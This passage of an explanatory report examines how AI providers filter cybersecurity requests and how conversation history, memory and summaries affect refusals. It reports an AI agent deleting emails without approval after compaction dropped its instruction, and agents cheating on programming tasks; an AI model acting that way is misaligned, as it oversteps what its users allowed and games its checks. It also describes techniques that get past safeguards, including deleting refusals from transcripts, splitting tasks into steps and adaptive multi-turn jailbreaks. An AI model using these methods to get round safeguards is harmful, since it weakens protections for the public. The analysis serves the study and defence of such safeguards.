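| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system is clearly cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a large Claude model. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as weak as the first, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between tests, which makes the results harder to compare. Anthropic claims 87% fewer blocks by comparing the new system's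 rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with the first system in the table.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Paid testers in the bounty programme also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme succeeded with considerable effort and automated tools. Paid testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than one might assume from the hours spent.

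OpenAI introduced its own activation classifiers in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. It trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three, relies on text classifiers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but this figure doesn't measure how much still got through.

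Anthropic's tests all concerned weapons, so they show how well this kind of filter can work but not how well it works against hacking. Few people have a legitimate reason to purify a restricted chemical, but security testers write programs that exploit weaknesses as part of their job, so a filter for hacking has to distinguish illegal requests from similar ones that testers make for work.

### Four categories of cyber use

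Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, to distinguish four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
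| Low-risk dual use | Finding a weakness that other widely available tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing a known weakness in program code | Allow |

The first category includes some activities with honest uses. Defenders regularly practise evading detection, for example, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because attackers gain much more from it than defenders do. High-risk dual-use activities are part of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic acknowledges that only the user's identity and authorisation separate legitimate cases from harmful ones, but for now it blocks both.

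The boundary also depends on what other AI models can do. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding weaknesses that other widely available models would miss, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix the rest. As competing models improve, Anthropic could move a weakness from the high-risk to the low-risk category, so a user who makes the same request a year later could get a different answer.

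### The safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer sets the score needed to trigger a block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. The company calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

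To illustrate the trade-off, suppose users send 100,000 requests about security, of which 1,000 are harmful and 99,000 legitimate. The classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and the service blocks any request that scores above the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Chance that at least one of ten harmful tries gets past the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
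| 0.8 | 200 | 495 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2,970 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 14,850 | 10% |

The figures in the last column hold only if the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Lowering the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 150 more harmful requests and blocks 2,475 more legitimate ones, or about 17 false refusals for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches only 40 more harmful requests and blocks another 11,880 legitimate ones, or 297 for each extra catch. The second step makes sense only if the developer thinks that missing a harmful request is at least 297 times as bad as turning away a legitimate user. At a cutoff of 0.2, about 94% of blocked requests would be legitimate. One in ten attackers who tried ten times would still get a harmful request past the filter, though the model might then refuse it.

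The margin also weakens some jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a request's score by 0.3. A clearly harmful request that would have scored 0.9 now scores 0.6, which is below a cutoff of 0.8 but not one of 0.5. With the lower cutoff, the jailbreak lets through only requests that would have scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and more of those are harmless. Anthropic said in June 2026 that every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 up to then had been of this minor kind.

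Developers can stop more jailbreaks while blocking less traffic by training a better classifier. Sharma and colleagues' prototype blocked about 44% of traffic, but an improved version with the same written rules blocked about 1.7% and also stopped more of the sampled jailbreaks. No attackers had targeted the improved version directly, so its security advantage may be smaller than these results suggest.

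A developer that adds a filter quickly may have to accept more false refusals. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after briefly withdrawing it, it had added a classifier for one jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### What the user sees

When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which may comply fully, give limited help or refuse. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could do the same. For easy tasks, the fallback therefore takes little away from honest users and hardly hinders attackers. It matters most for tasks that only the stronger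 model can do.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* shows how sensitive the filters were at first. In June 2026 the newsletter's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filters switched the chat to the weaker model. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal reply. The article also reports that Anthropic had planned to worsen Fable 5's answers to certain requests about developing AI models without telling the user. After an outcry from AI researchers, it adopted a visible fallback instead.

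Secretly degrading answers would help somewhat against a persistent attacker, because a visible block reveals which wording triggered the filter. But honest users could not tell a deliberately bad answer from an ordinary mistake, and in security work, relying on a bad answer could leave a system exposed.

OpenAI's filters usually delay or withhold a reply. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a check can slow an answer, which continues if the system can provide it safely. Otherwise the user may get nothing. A notice about a check does not mean that OpenAI has found a violation of its rules. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-5.6 users can choose to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic makes this kind of switch automatically, as OpenAI did earlier in 2026 when it rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex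 to GPT-5.2.

The help page advises users with an allowed request to try again with a narrower scope and a defensive aim, and to leave out unnecessary detail about exploits. It adds that new wording does not change what the policy allows. New wording can still change a classifier's score, because the classifier evaluates only the text. OpenAI's account reviews also treat repeated attempts at some kinds of exploit work as a warning sign, so a legitimate researcher who follows the advice and keeps trying may attract more scrutiny.

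### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a company loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A verified name, an employer and a stated use make a claim of permission more credible than the text of a request can, and they let the company hold someone responsible. Anthropic vets security professionals through its Cyber Verification Program. It also gives a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos 5 for defensive work. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards.

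OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Individuals can verify their identity and apply, and organisations can apply for their teams. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security, because a criminal could otherwise steal a trusted account and use its privileges. The first level, Daybreak Blue, loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's general models. A second level, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval and gives access to specialist models.

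OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra tasks that required it to write a program proving that a weakness is real. It completed 2.4% of them with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission to test their own defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. These increases come from OpenAI knowing who is asking, not from rewording the prompt. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests.

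Verifying a user's identity still does not show that the user has permission to test a particular target. A verified consultant may have a contract to test one company's network but not another's. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI acknowledges that trusted access does not set the scope of a job, and tells them to check each sensitive action against the approved scope before the model carries it out. So for vetted users, OpenAI leaves part of the enforcement to the customer.

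Vetting also favours people who are easy to vet. An independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, be unwilling to hand over identity documents, or live in a country where OpenAI restricts access. A small team may lack the time to apply and wait. Such people find and report many weaknesses, and small organisations without security staff have good reason to want an AI model's help. A well-funded criminal group, however, can try to obtain or steal a verified account. The order in which companies open access makes the problem worse. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, with Daybreak Blue to follow, and the company expected legitimate users to face more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

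OpenAI partly answers this objection by letting individuals as well as companies apply and by planning to widen access in phases. In *Cyber Safety*, a page about GPT-5.3-Codex, the company conceded that trusted access "may not be a good fit for everyone" and planned to replace most checks on accounts with checks on individual requests. Exclusion from the specialist models may also be less of a disadvantage than it seems. The Next Web reports that the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol at finding weaknesses and writing them up.

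Checks on individual requests would help an unvetted developer who asks for help fixing a known weakness, because the text of the request shows that it is harmless. They would do little for an independent researcher who asks for a working exploit to convince a software maker that a flaw is real, because an attacker could send the same request.

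## How earlier messages and stored memory reach later answers

Much of the text that models and filters evaluate can be older than the user's latest message. An earlier refusal, an uploaded file or a note saved months ago can change how a service handles a new request.

### The transcript

Answering a message doesn't change a chat model's parameters, so the model itself retains nothing between turns. Instead, the program around it sends the whole conversation again with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers whose programs call Claude directly, describes this as the default, and OpenAI also treats each request as independent. Both companies can store a conversation on their servers so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to process it. OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens in a stored conversation every time the user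 adds a message.

The service therefore draws the third reply in a conversation from

π(y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃),

where each x is a user message and each y is a complete reply. If y₁ was a refusal, it influences y₃ as text that the model reads, but it does not bind the model. It may make another refusal more likely, as Yang and colleagues found in their experiments. A warning or a stated reason can also influence the next answer. A partial answer gives the user something to ask about, and a follow-up such as "explain the second point" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what that point was.

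With some OpenAI models, developers can resend the model's earlier chain of thought along with the conversation. OpenAI encrypts this chain of thought before passing it to the developer. The model can then read its reasons for refusing as well as the refusal itself.

The model cannot check that the transcript is genuine. Anthropic tells developers that they can write Claude's earlier replies themselves, which is useful for showing the model a good answer. But a developer can also delete a refusal, and the model will then answer as if it had never refused. Claude 4.5 and earlier models also let developers write the opening words of Claude's next reply, but later models reject such requests. This restriction matters because, as Qi and colleagues found, safety training mostly affected a reply's first few words.

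### Summaries of long conversations

Resending a conversation takes more tokens as it grows. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the twentieth request contains about 20,000 tokens, and the twenty requests together contain 210,000. A model's context window is the most text it can handle at once. For most current Claude models on paid plans, it is a million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude summarises earlier messages when a conversation approaches the limit. Anthropic keeps the full history for Claude to consult, but the summary replaces the old messages in the context.

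Developers call this kind of summarizing compaction. A good summary would record the user's request and that the model declined it because nothing showed the user had permission. A worse one might mention only the request, which would then look like unfinished work. Two studies from 2026 suggest that such losses are likely, although they examined users' instructions, not refusals.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) access to an email inbox. They asked it to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, the step that replaces the conversation with a summary. Afterward, a scripted message that approved no deletions told the agent to continue, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

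The summary kept the instruction to wait for approval in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent made unapproved deletions in 2 of those 25 sessions, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore caused many of the deletions, though repeating it did not prevent them all.

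In a broader test, Wang and colleagues planted instructions in long conversations, and on average only 17% survived summarising. Most of the models writing the summaries were small or open ones. Stronger models can do better. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints, but Claude Opus 4.6 still left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

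The losses grew with repeated compaction. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, because the agent wrote each new summary from the previous one and nothing restored a lost rule. Some agents also cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules do not explain why they started.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. The summaries lost about 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task. Refusals do little to help continue a task, so summaries may often omit them too.

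A summary that drops a refusal may also drop a false claim of permission or a partial answer that the user meant to build on, so the next answer is not always less safe. The summary may also drop an honest administrator's explanation, and the model might then refuse a request it had already agreed to. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of instructions by extracting them separately and adding them to the end of the summary. Developers could try the same with refusals and the reasons for them.

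### Memory, files and connected documents

A new conversation starts without the old transcript, but it can include information saved from earlier ones. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes how assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude save information about users and insert it into later contexts. Because these features store preferences, goals and personal history, they are probably more likely to record that a user works in security than that the model once refused a request.

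Such memories can weaken refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that harmless memories made models substantially less safe by changing how they judged the intent behind harmful requests. The researchers tested each harmful request in a single turn, so their results do not show what happens when a user persists. Memory may also make an unverified claim look more credible. In the original conversation, the model can see that the user claimed to be a security tester without giving evidence, but a short saved note may state the claim as fact.

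Models also use memories that are irrelevant to the request. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models would bring stored information into unrelated subjects, and found a median failure rate of 53%. A stored note about security work could therefore affect the answer to an unrelated request, perhaps by making the model more suspicious.

Project files can bring back old text in the same way. Claude loads only the parts of a project's files that seem relevant to the new question, so a document may reach the model in one chat but not in the next. If a user has saved an earlier conversation as a file, its refusals and answers can reach the model again. Coding agents keep notes in files so they can resume work later, and criminals have also used such files. Connected services, such as an email account, can add text that somebody else wrote.

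### What the filters read

Anthropic's filters for its Fable models check everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Anthropic warns in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that content the user did not type can therefore trigger a block. For example, a request to summarize a security bulletin might be blocked because the bulletin contains attack code.

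An old request can also cause further blocks. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the less capable model unless the user switches back. If the user switches back while the blocked request is still in the conversation, the filters may block the next message, even if it is harmless. Anthropic says editing the earlier message often helps.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers that after a filter stops a reply, their program must remove or reword the turn that triggered it, or clear the history, because otherwise the blocks will continue. Anthropic calls these stops refusals, but this report calls them provider blocks. The program receives a block as a separate signal, which can include a category such as cyber. The model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, which the program can resend like any other reply.

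Repeated blocks may be a bigger problem for honest users in security than in some other fields. As of September 2026, Anthropic's rates of mistaken blocks were lowest in biology, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to copy its models, and higher in cybersecurity. An old blocked request does little to stop an attacker, who can delete it and thereby also remove evidence that the filters could have used.

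### An example

Suppose Ana, a volunteer, looks after a village hall's online booking system, and nobody remembers the administrator password. Her chat service saves memories and has filters that check everything the model reads. The conversation is too short to need a summary.

| Step | What happens | What the model reads | What the filters read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Ana asks how to get into the system without the password. The model refuses because nothing shows that she has permission. | Ana's message | Ana's message and the refusal |
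| Turn 2 | Ana explains that she is the hall's treasurer and uploads the supplier's manual. The model points her to the official reset procedure. | Turn 1, the new message and the manual | The same text and the new reply |
| Turn 3 | Ana asks for an email telling the other volunteers about the new password rules. The model writes it. | Turns 1 and 2, the manual and the new message | The same text and the new reply |
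| New chat, a week later | Ana asks how to add accounts for two volunteers. The model explains. | A saved note that Ana is the treasurer and runs the booking system, and the new message | The same text and the new reply |

The email in turn 3 is harmless, but the filters also scan the request from turn 1. If that request had scored just below the cutoff, a later detail could push the conversation over it, and the filters would block Ana while she was writing to her colleagues. She could edit turn 1, but that might remove the refusal from the model's context.

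The model's input in the new chat includes the note about Ana's role, which nobody has verified, but not the refusal or the manual. If she asked her first question again, the model might answer it because of that note.

### Safeguards that link conversations on purpose

OpenAI designed its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra assuming that users may combine steps that are each allowed into something harmful, working across sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI therefore carries some information about users' behaviour from one conversation to another.

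OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced one way to carry earlier warning signs into later answers. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about these signs. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. At first they covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but the company named cybersecurity as a possible later use.

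In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The announcement gives no starting rates, so these figures do not show how often the model still failed.

By September 2026, OpenAI had reported improving how its safeguards handle context across conversations, as part of its work against cyber abuse. Astra's system card describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals from different conversations. The tests it reports for this safeguard cover self-harm and violence, so they are weak evidence about hacking.

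OpenAI's monitoring systems also examine more context for accounts the company considers higher risk. This and the stricter refusal boundary for those accounts make it harder to get around an earlier refusal by opening a new chat.

An account's history can be misleading. OpenAI's safety summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so some contained errors. The announcement describes no way for users to read or correct the summaries. In cybersecurity, even an accurate history may look suspicious, because a consultant who tests a different client's network every week could build up much the same history as an intruder.

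Linking conversations also requires a way to recognise the user, such as the identifiers that developers can attach to their end users' requests. If OpenAI blocks an identifier after a clear violation, it cannot currently reverse the block. According to its guidance, OpenAI applies these measures to suspicious biological or chemical activity and relies on developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A separate OpenAI system monitors whether Astra itself exceeds its instructions, but it cannot link some requests into one conversation because they carry no lasting identifier.

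### Retention and privacy

A company has to keep some information about conversations to link them, and many customers do not want it to. A security tester's chats may describe weaknesses that a client has not yet fixed, and the tester may have promised not to let another company store those details.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs from its most capable class of models, which includes Fable 5, to be available for safety work for 30 days on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems screen the retained text, and a small group of approved staff can review flagged conversations. If classifiers flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and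 the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

Under this rule, organisations could not use these models with zero data retention, which means that the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses complained that the rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. In September 2026, Anthropic began to relax the rule and promised a system that would eventually offer the same privacy protections while maintaining its safeguards. A more recent version of Anthropic's developer guide, which covers Fable 5.2, still excludes this class of models from zero data retention.

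Willing also reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor conversations without retaining prompts and outputs. Because OpenAI respects its zero-retention commitments when it monitors Astra's own behaviour, it cannot always give users a detailed explanation when it stops a conversation. If a company kept only a risk score, it could still link a user's conversations, but neither the user nor a reviewer could check the text behind the score.

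### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

Memory and cross-conversation safeguards carry information about a user into that user's own later chats. This is different from data leaking between users, as happened in March 2023, when some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats and may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation.

OpenAI traced this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user information. The servers shared a pool of connections to the store. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the data could remain in the connection, and the next request could receive it even if that request came from another user. Usually this caused an error, but if the data was of the expected type, the server accepted it. A change to the servers on 20 March made the fault more common by increasing the number of cancelled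 requests.

The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, though not their full card numbers. OpenAI patched the library and added checks that returned data belonged to the user who requested it. The language model did not cause the leak, so training the model differently would not have prevented it.

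## Experiments that change only the conversation before a request

Records of ordinary conversations cannot easily show whether one refusal makes the next more likely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a test in which the success rate of attacks fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. The refusal may have made the model more careful. But models also tend to refuse the most obviously harmful requests first, and those would be hard to get answered in any conversation. To separate the two explanations, researchers keep the final request the same and change only the text before it.

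### How 3R-Bench works

The most direct test of this kind on hacking questions is 3R-Bench, which Yang and colleagues built from the forum questions described earlier. They picked 300 candidates from 13,765 suitable questions on Security StackExchange, an English-language site, and kept the 150 on which all three of their experts agreed. The set consists of the 50 ambiguous questions, 50 benign ones with a clear defensive, educational or administrative purpose, and 50 high-risk ones whose full answers could directly help someone break in, steal passwords or spread malware. Real users do not ask these three kinds of question in equal numbers, so the overall rates do not estimate the rates in everyday use.

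The researchers first asked each of eight models every question once, with no prior conversation. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the three versions of GPT-5.6, and three models from Chinese companies, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next. They often helped even with high-risk questions. On the 25 high-risk questions that the researchers reused in a later experiment, the models fully complied in 102 of 200 trials, so in about half of these trials there was no refusal for a longer conversation to weaken.

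Next, the researchers added an invented history in which the user asks the question twice and the assistant either accepts both times or refuses both times. The user then asks a third time. This final request is identical in every version. A model that was consistent in the sense defined earlier would give the same answer with or without the history.

### Invented refusals and acceptances

The models did not do so. The table gives the number of the 50 ambiguous questions with which each model fully complied.

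| Model | No history | After two refusals | After two acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 37 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 39 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 24 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 21 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33 | 20 | 36 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33 | 25 | 44 |
| GLM-5 | 38 | 19 | 47 |
| Qwen3-Next | 48 | 46 | 50 |
| All (of 400) | 301 (75.3%) | 231 (57.8%) | 324 (81.0%) |

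All eight models complied less often after refusals than with no history. Seven complied more often after acceptances than after refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, and it was also the only model that complied less often after acceptances than with no history.

Yang and colleagues paired each model's answer to a question after refusals with its answer to the same question after acceptances, so the comparison isn't affected by how hard the questions are or how strict the models are. In 281 of the 400 pairs, the history made no difference to whether the model fully complied. In 106 pairs the model fully complied only after acceptances, and in 13 only after refusals. The difference of 93 pairs is the 23-point gap between the two rates. If the history had no effect, the 119 pairs with different outcomes should have split roughly evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split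 of 106 to 13. The pairs are not fully independent, because eight models answered the same 50 questions, so Yang and colleagues resampled whole questions and got a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 30 points for the gap.

Compared with no history, the invented refusals lowered full compliance by 17.5 points, while the acceptances raised it by only 5.75. The models rarely copied the invented refusals outright. Their own refusals rose from 9 to 35, while bounded assistance rose from 76 to 128.

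In repeated trials, earlier refusals again lowered compliance, but earlier acceptances did not consistently raise it. In one set, with 20 questions, five models and three replies per condition, the models fully complied 93.0% of the time with no history, 74.3% after refusals and 90.0% after acceptances. In another set, with ten questions and all eight models, acceptances raised compliance by 6 to 10 percentage points in each of three rounds. An earlier acceptance may therefore make some models slightly more likely to comply, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that refusals lower compliance.

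Yang and colleagues also tested whether the earlier conversation had to concern the same task to affect compliance. They used 20 ambiguous questions and replaced the acceptances with an answer of similar length about resetting a password. The models fully complied in 67 of 160 trials after refusals, 108 after the unrelated answer and 123 after acceptances of the question itself, so most of the gap remained with the unrelated answer. The researchers conclude that even unrelated acceptance increases compliance relative to refusal. But the absence of a refusal could alone explain the increase. A better test would also include trials with no history and trials with a refusal of an unrelated request.

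After two invented refusals, the models still fully complied with benign questions in 397 of 400 trials. An earlier mistaken refusal should therefore rarely stop an administrator from getting help with a plainly harmless question.

Yang and colleagues give a high-risk example in which conversation history mattered more. MiniMax M2.5 refused a question about getting past a limit on login attempts when the question came first, but fully complied after two invented acceptances. The experts had judged that the model should refuse this question, so the invented history caused a safeguard failure, not just an inconsistency.

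### Breaking a task into steps

Yang and colleagues found that models complied less often at the end of a conversation that split a forbidden job into smaller requests, as attackers sometimes do, than when they received the original question alone. They took 75 questions, 25 of each kind, and wrote conversations in which the user asked for an explanation of the task, then whether it was feasible, then for a limited demonstration, and finally for another version of the demonstration. Full compliance fell from 445 of 600 trials (74.2%) with the original question alone to 343 (57.2%) at the end of these conversations. In 147 pairs the model complied only with the direct question, and in 45 only at the end of the conversation.

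The change varied widely by model. Full compliance fell from 67 cases to 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 72 to 37 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 46 to 15 for MiniMax M2.5. These three declines total 113 cases, more than the net fall of 102 across all eight models. Full compliance rose from 44 to 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 39 to 46 for Terra, and fell slightly for the other three.

The increases for Sol and Terra are partly due to OpenAI's filters, which blocked 29 of the direct requests to these two models but none at the end of the longer conversations. The published counts imply that the models fully complied in 14 of those 29 cases when the filters didn't block them, which accounts for most of their combined gain of 22. Splitting the task made most models more cautious, but it appears to have made the filters less likely to block a request. A test that ignored provider blocks would have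 hidden this difference, though chance may have contributed to it because each request went to each model only once in each condition.

Unlike the first experiment, this one also changes the request. In the direct version, the model gets the original question, while the longer conversation ends with a request for another demonstration. An explanation might have satisfied someone who asked a general question on the forum, so the final request may go further than the original question. That could explain why compliance fell even for benign questions, from 199 of 200 trials to 180.

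Models also do worse at ordinary tasks when the instructions arrive in pieces. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause this, using 627 tasks such as programming and mathematics. The researchers replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with a bare acknowledgement. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among 237 conversations selected because splitting the task had lowered the score, replacing a single earlier reply improved the result in 64%. Earlier replies can therefore lower scores, but the harm usually comes from particular turns.

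However, general confusion is unlikely to explain most of the fall in 3R-Bench. When Yang and colleagues split the tasks, refusals rose from 23 to 162, while bounded assistance changed little, from 103 to 95. A model that had lost track of the task would be more likely to give a poor answer than to refuse.

Another possibility is that seeing the steps together helped the models recognise what the user was trying to achieve. Yang and colleagues searched the replies for wording that referred to the earlier conversation. They found it in 57 of the 105 replies where a model refused after complying with the direct question, but in only 14 of the 298 where it complied both times. For MiniMax M2.5, the figures were 21 of 24 and none of 15.

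This suggests that the models used the history when they refused, but it does not prove that the history made them recognise harmful intent. The researchers devised the search after seeing the results and did not check its accuracy. A model may also mention an earlier step because that is a natural way to word a refusal, whatever caused the refusal. When the final message said that the demonstration had failed, 31% of new refusals and 23% of responses that still complied referred to earlier turns, a much smaller difference. Compliance also fell on benign questions, where there was no harmful intent to recognise.

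The message about failure had no consistent effect of its own. It raised full compliance from 57.2% to 60.3% in the main experiment but lowered it from 39.0% to 29.3% in repeated trials. The overall fall also appeared in the repeated trials, where compliance with the direct questions was 78.0%.

### When the refusal is real

Jordan used refusals that the models actually gave, instead of writing them as Yang and colleagues did. In August 2026, Jordan asked nine models for something large enough that they usually refused, then asked for a smaller version. Psychologists call this technique door-in-the-face, and salespeople and fundraisers use it on people. For comparison, Jordan also sent the models the smaller request with nothing before it.

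The main test used 60 requests for a critical opinion about a kind of institution, not hacking questions. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when that request came first and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. Three other Claude models also became more willing to answer after a refusal. With the same requests, a refusal made models from two other companies less willing to answer. The rate fell from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.7% to 1.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

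Jordan also put a harmless factual question on the same topic before the smaller request. The models answered it, but all nine then became less willing to answer the request, by an average of about 18 points. So an earlier answer does not generally make a model more helpful, and adding any conversation may change the result. Comparing refusals with acceptances in 3R-Bench is therefore more informative than comparing either with an empty conversation, because both histories contain the same number of turns.

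The gains disappeared when Jordan used requests from public safety tests, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. None of the six models became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 points. Hacking requests usually ask for usable material too, so this result is more relevant to them than the result about opinions. It also agrees with 3R-Bench, in which an earlier refusal made every model less likely to comply fully.

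The content of the request had a much stronger effect than the conversation history. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material that models had sometimes refused and rewrote each to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. Jordan calculated that they would have answered only about 29 of the originals on all four tries by chance. An explanation without instructions is close to what bounded assistance provides, so a model that answers the rewritten request has not necessarily abandoned its earlier refusal.

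The way researchers construct an earlier turn can also change the result. Jordan compares the door-in-the-face test with experiments by Meincke and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 mini a scripted history in which it had already agreed to a smaller request. The share of objectionable requests it did not refuse rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. When the same model had actually refused a larger request, Jordan found that its compliance changed by only about 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

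### Conversations designed to weaken refusals

None of these histories adapted to the model's replies. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, a second AI model wrote conversations aimed at a particular harmful request, adjusting each message to the previous reply for up to seven turns. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, which meant the reply fully carried out the request, counted as a failure of the safeguards.

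On 50 requests covering malware, other illegal activity and hate speech, the failure rate was 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85.5% and 89.0% for two versions of Llama 3, 94.5% for GPT-4o and 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the best of three single-message attacks in the same comparison, the failure rate was 39.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 70.5% for GPT-4o. All five models date from 2024, so the rates do not describe current systems.

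These rates also do not measure the effect of history alone, because the method rewords requests and retries when a message fails. To estimate how much each part contributed, the researchers removed the parts one at a time, using the smaller Llama 3 model and a different set of 100 requests. Removing all earlier conversation had the largest effect, lowering the attack's success rate by about a quarter. The full method had succeeded on 94% of these requests, so it must still have succeeded on around 70% without any history.

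In another experiment, the researchers kept the final request fixed and changed only the conversation before it. Compliance fell when they shuffled the earlier parts, shortened them or removed all but the last one or two. It also fell when they inserted a refusal, especially late in the conversation or in place of the opening. This supports the finding from 3R-Bench that a refusal left in the context makes further help less likely. The other results are harder to interpret because the test appears to start from conversations that had already succeeded, and almost any change to such a conversation is more likely to reduce compliance than to increase it.

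Measurements inside the smaller Llama 3 model fit the same account. The signal associated with refusal fell from 2.35 for the plain harmful request to 0.13 after the first turn of a designed conversation, and to about zero by the third. By contrast, when the tests for *ALTSTEER* placed one harmless exchange on a related topic before each harmful request, the share of requests that triggered its refusal detector fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. The two measurements are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that text designed to suppress a refusal signal can do so even when casual conversation barely weakens it.

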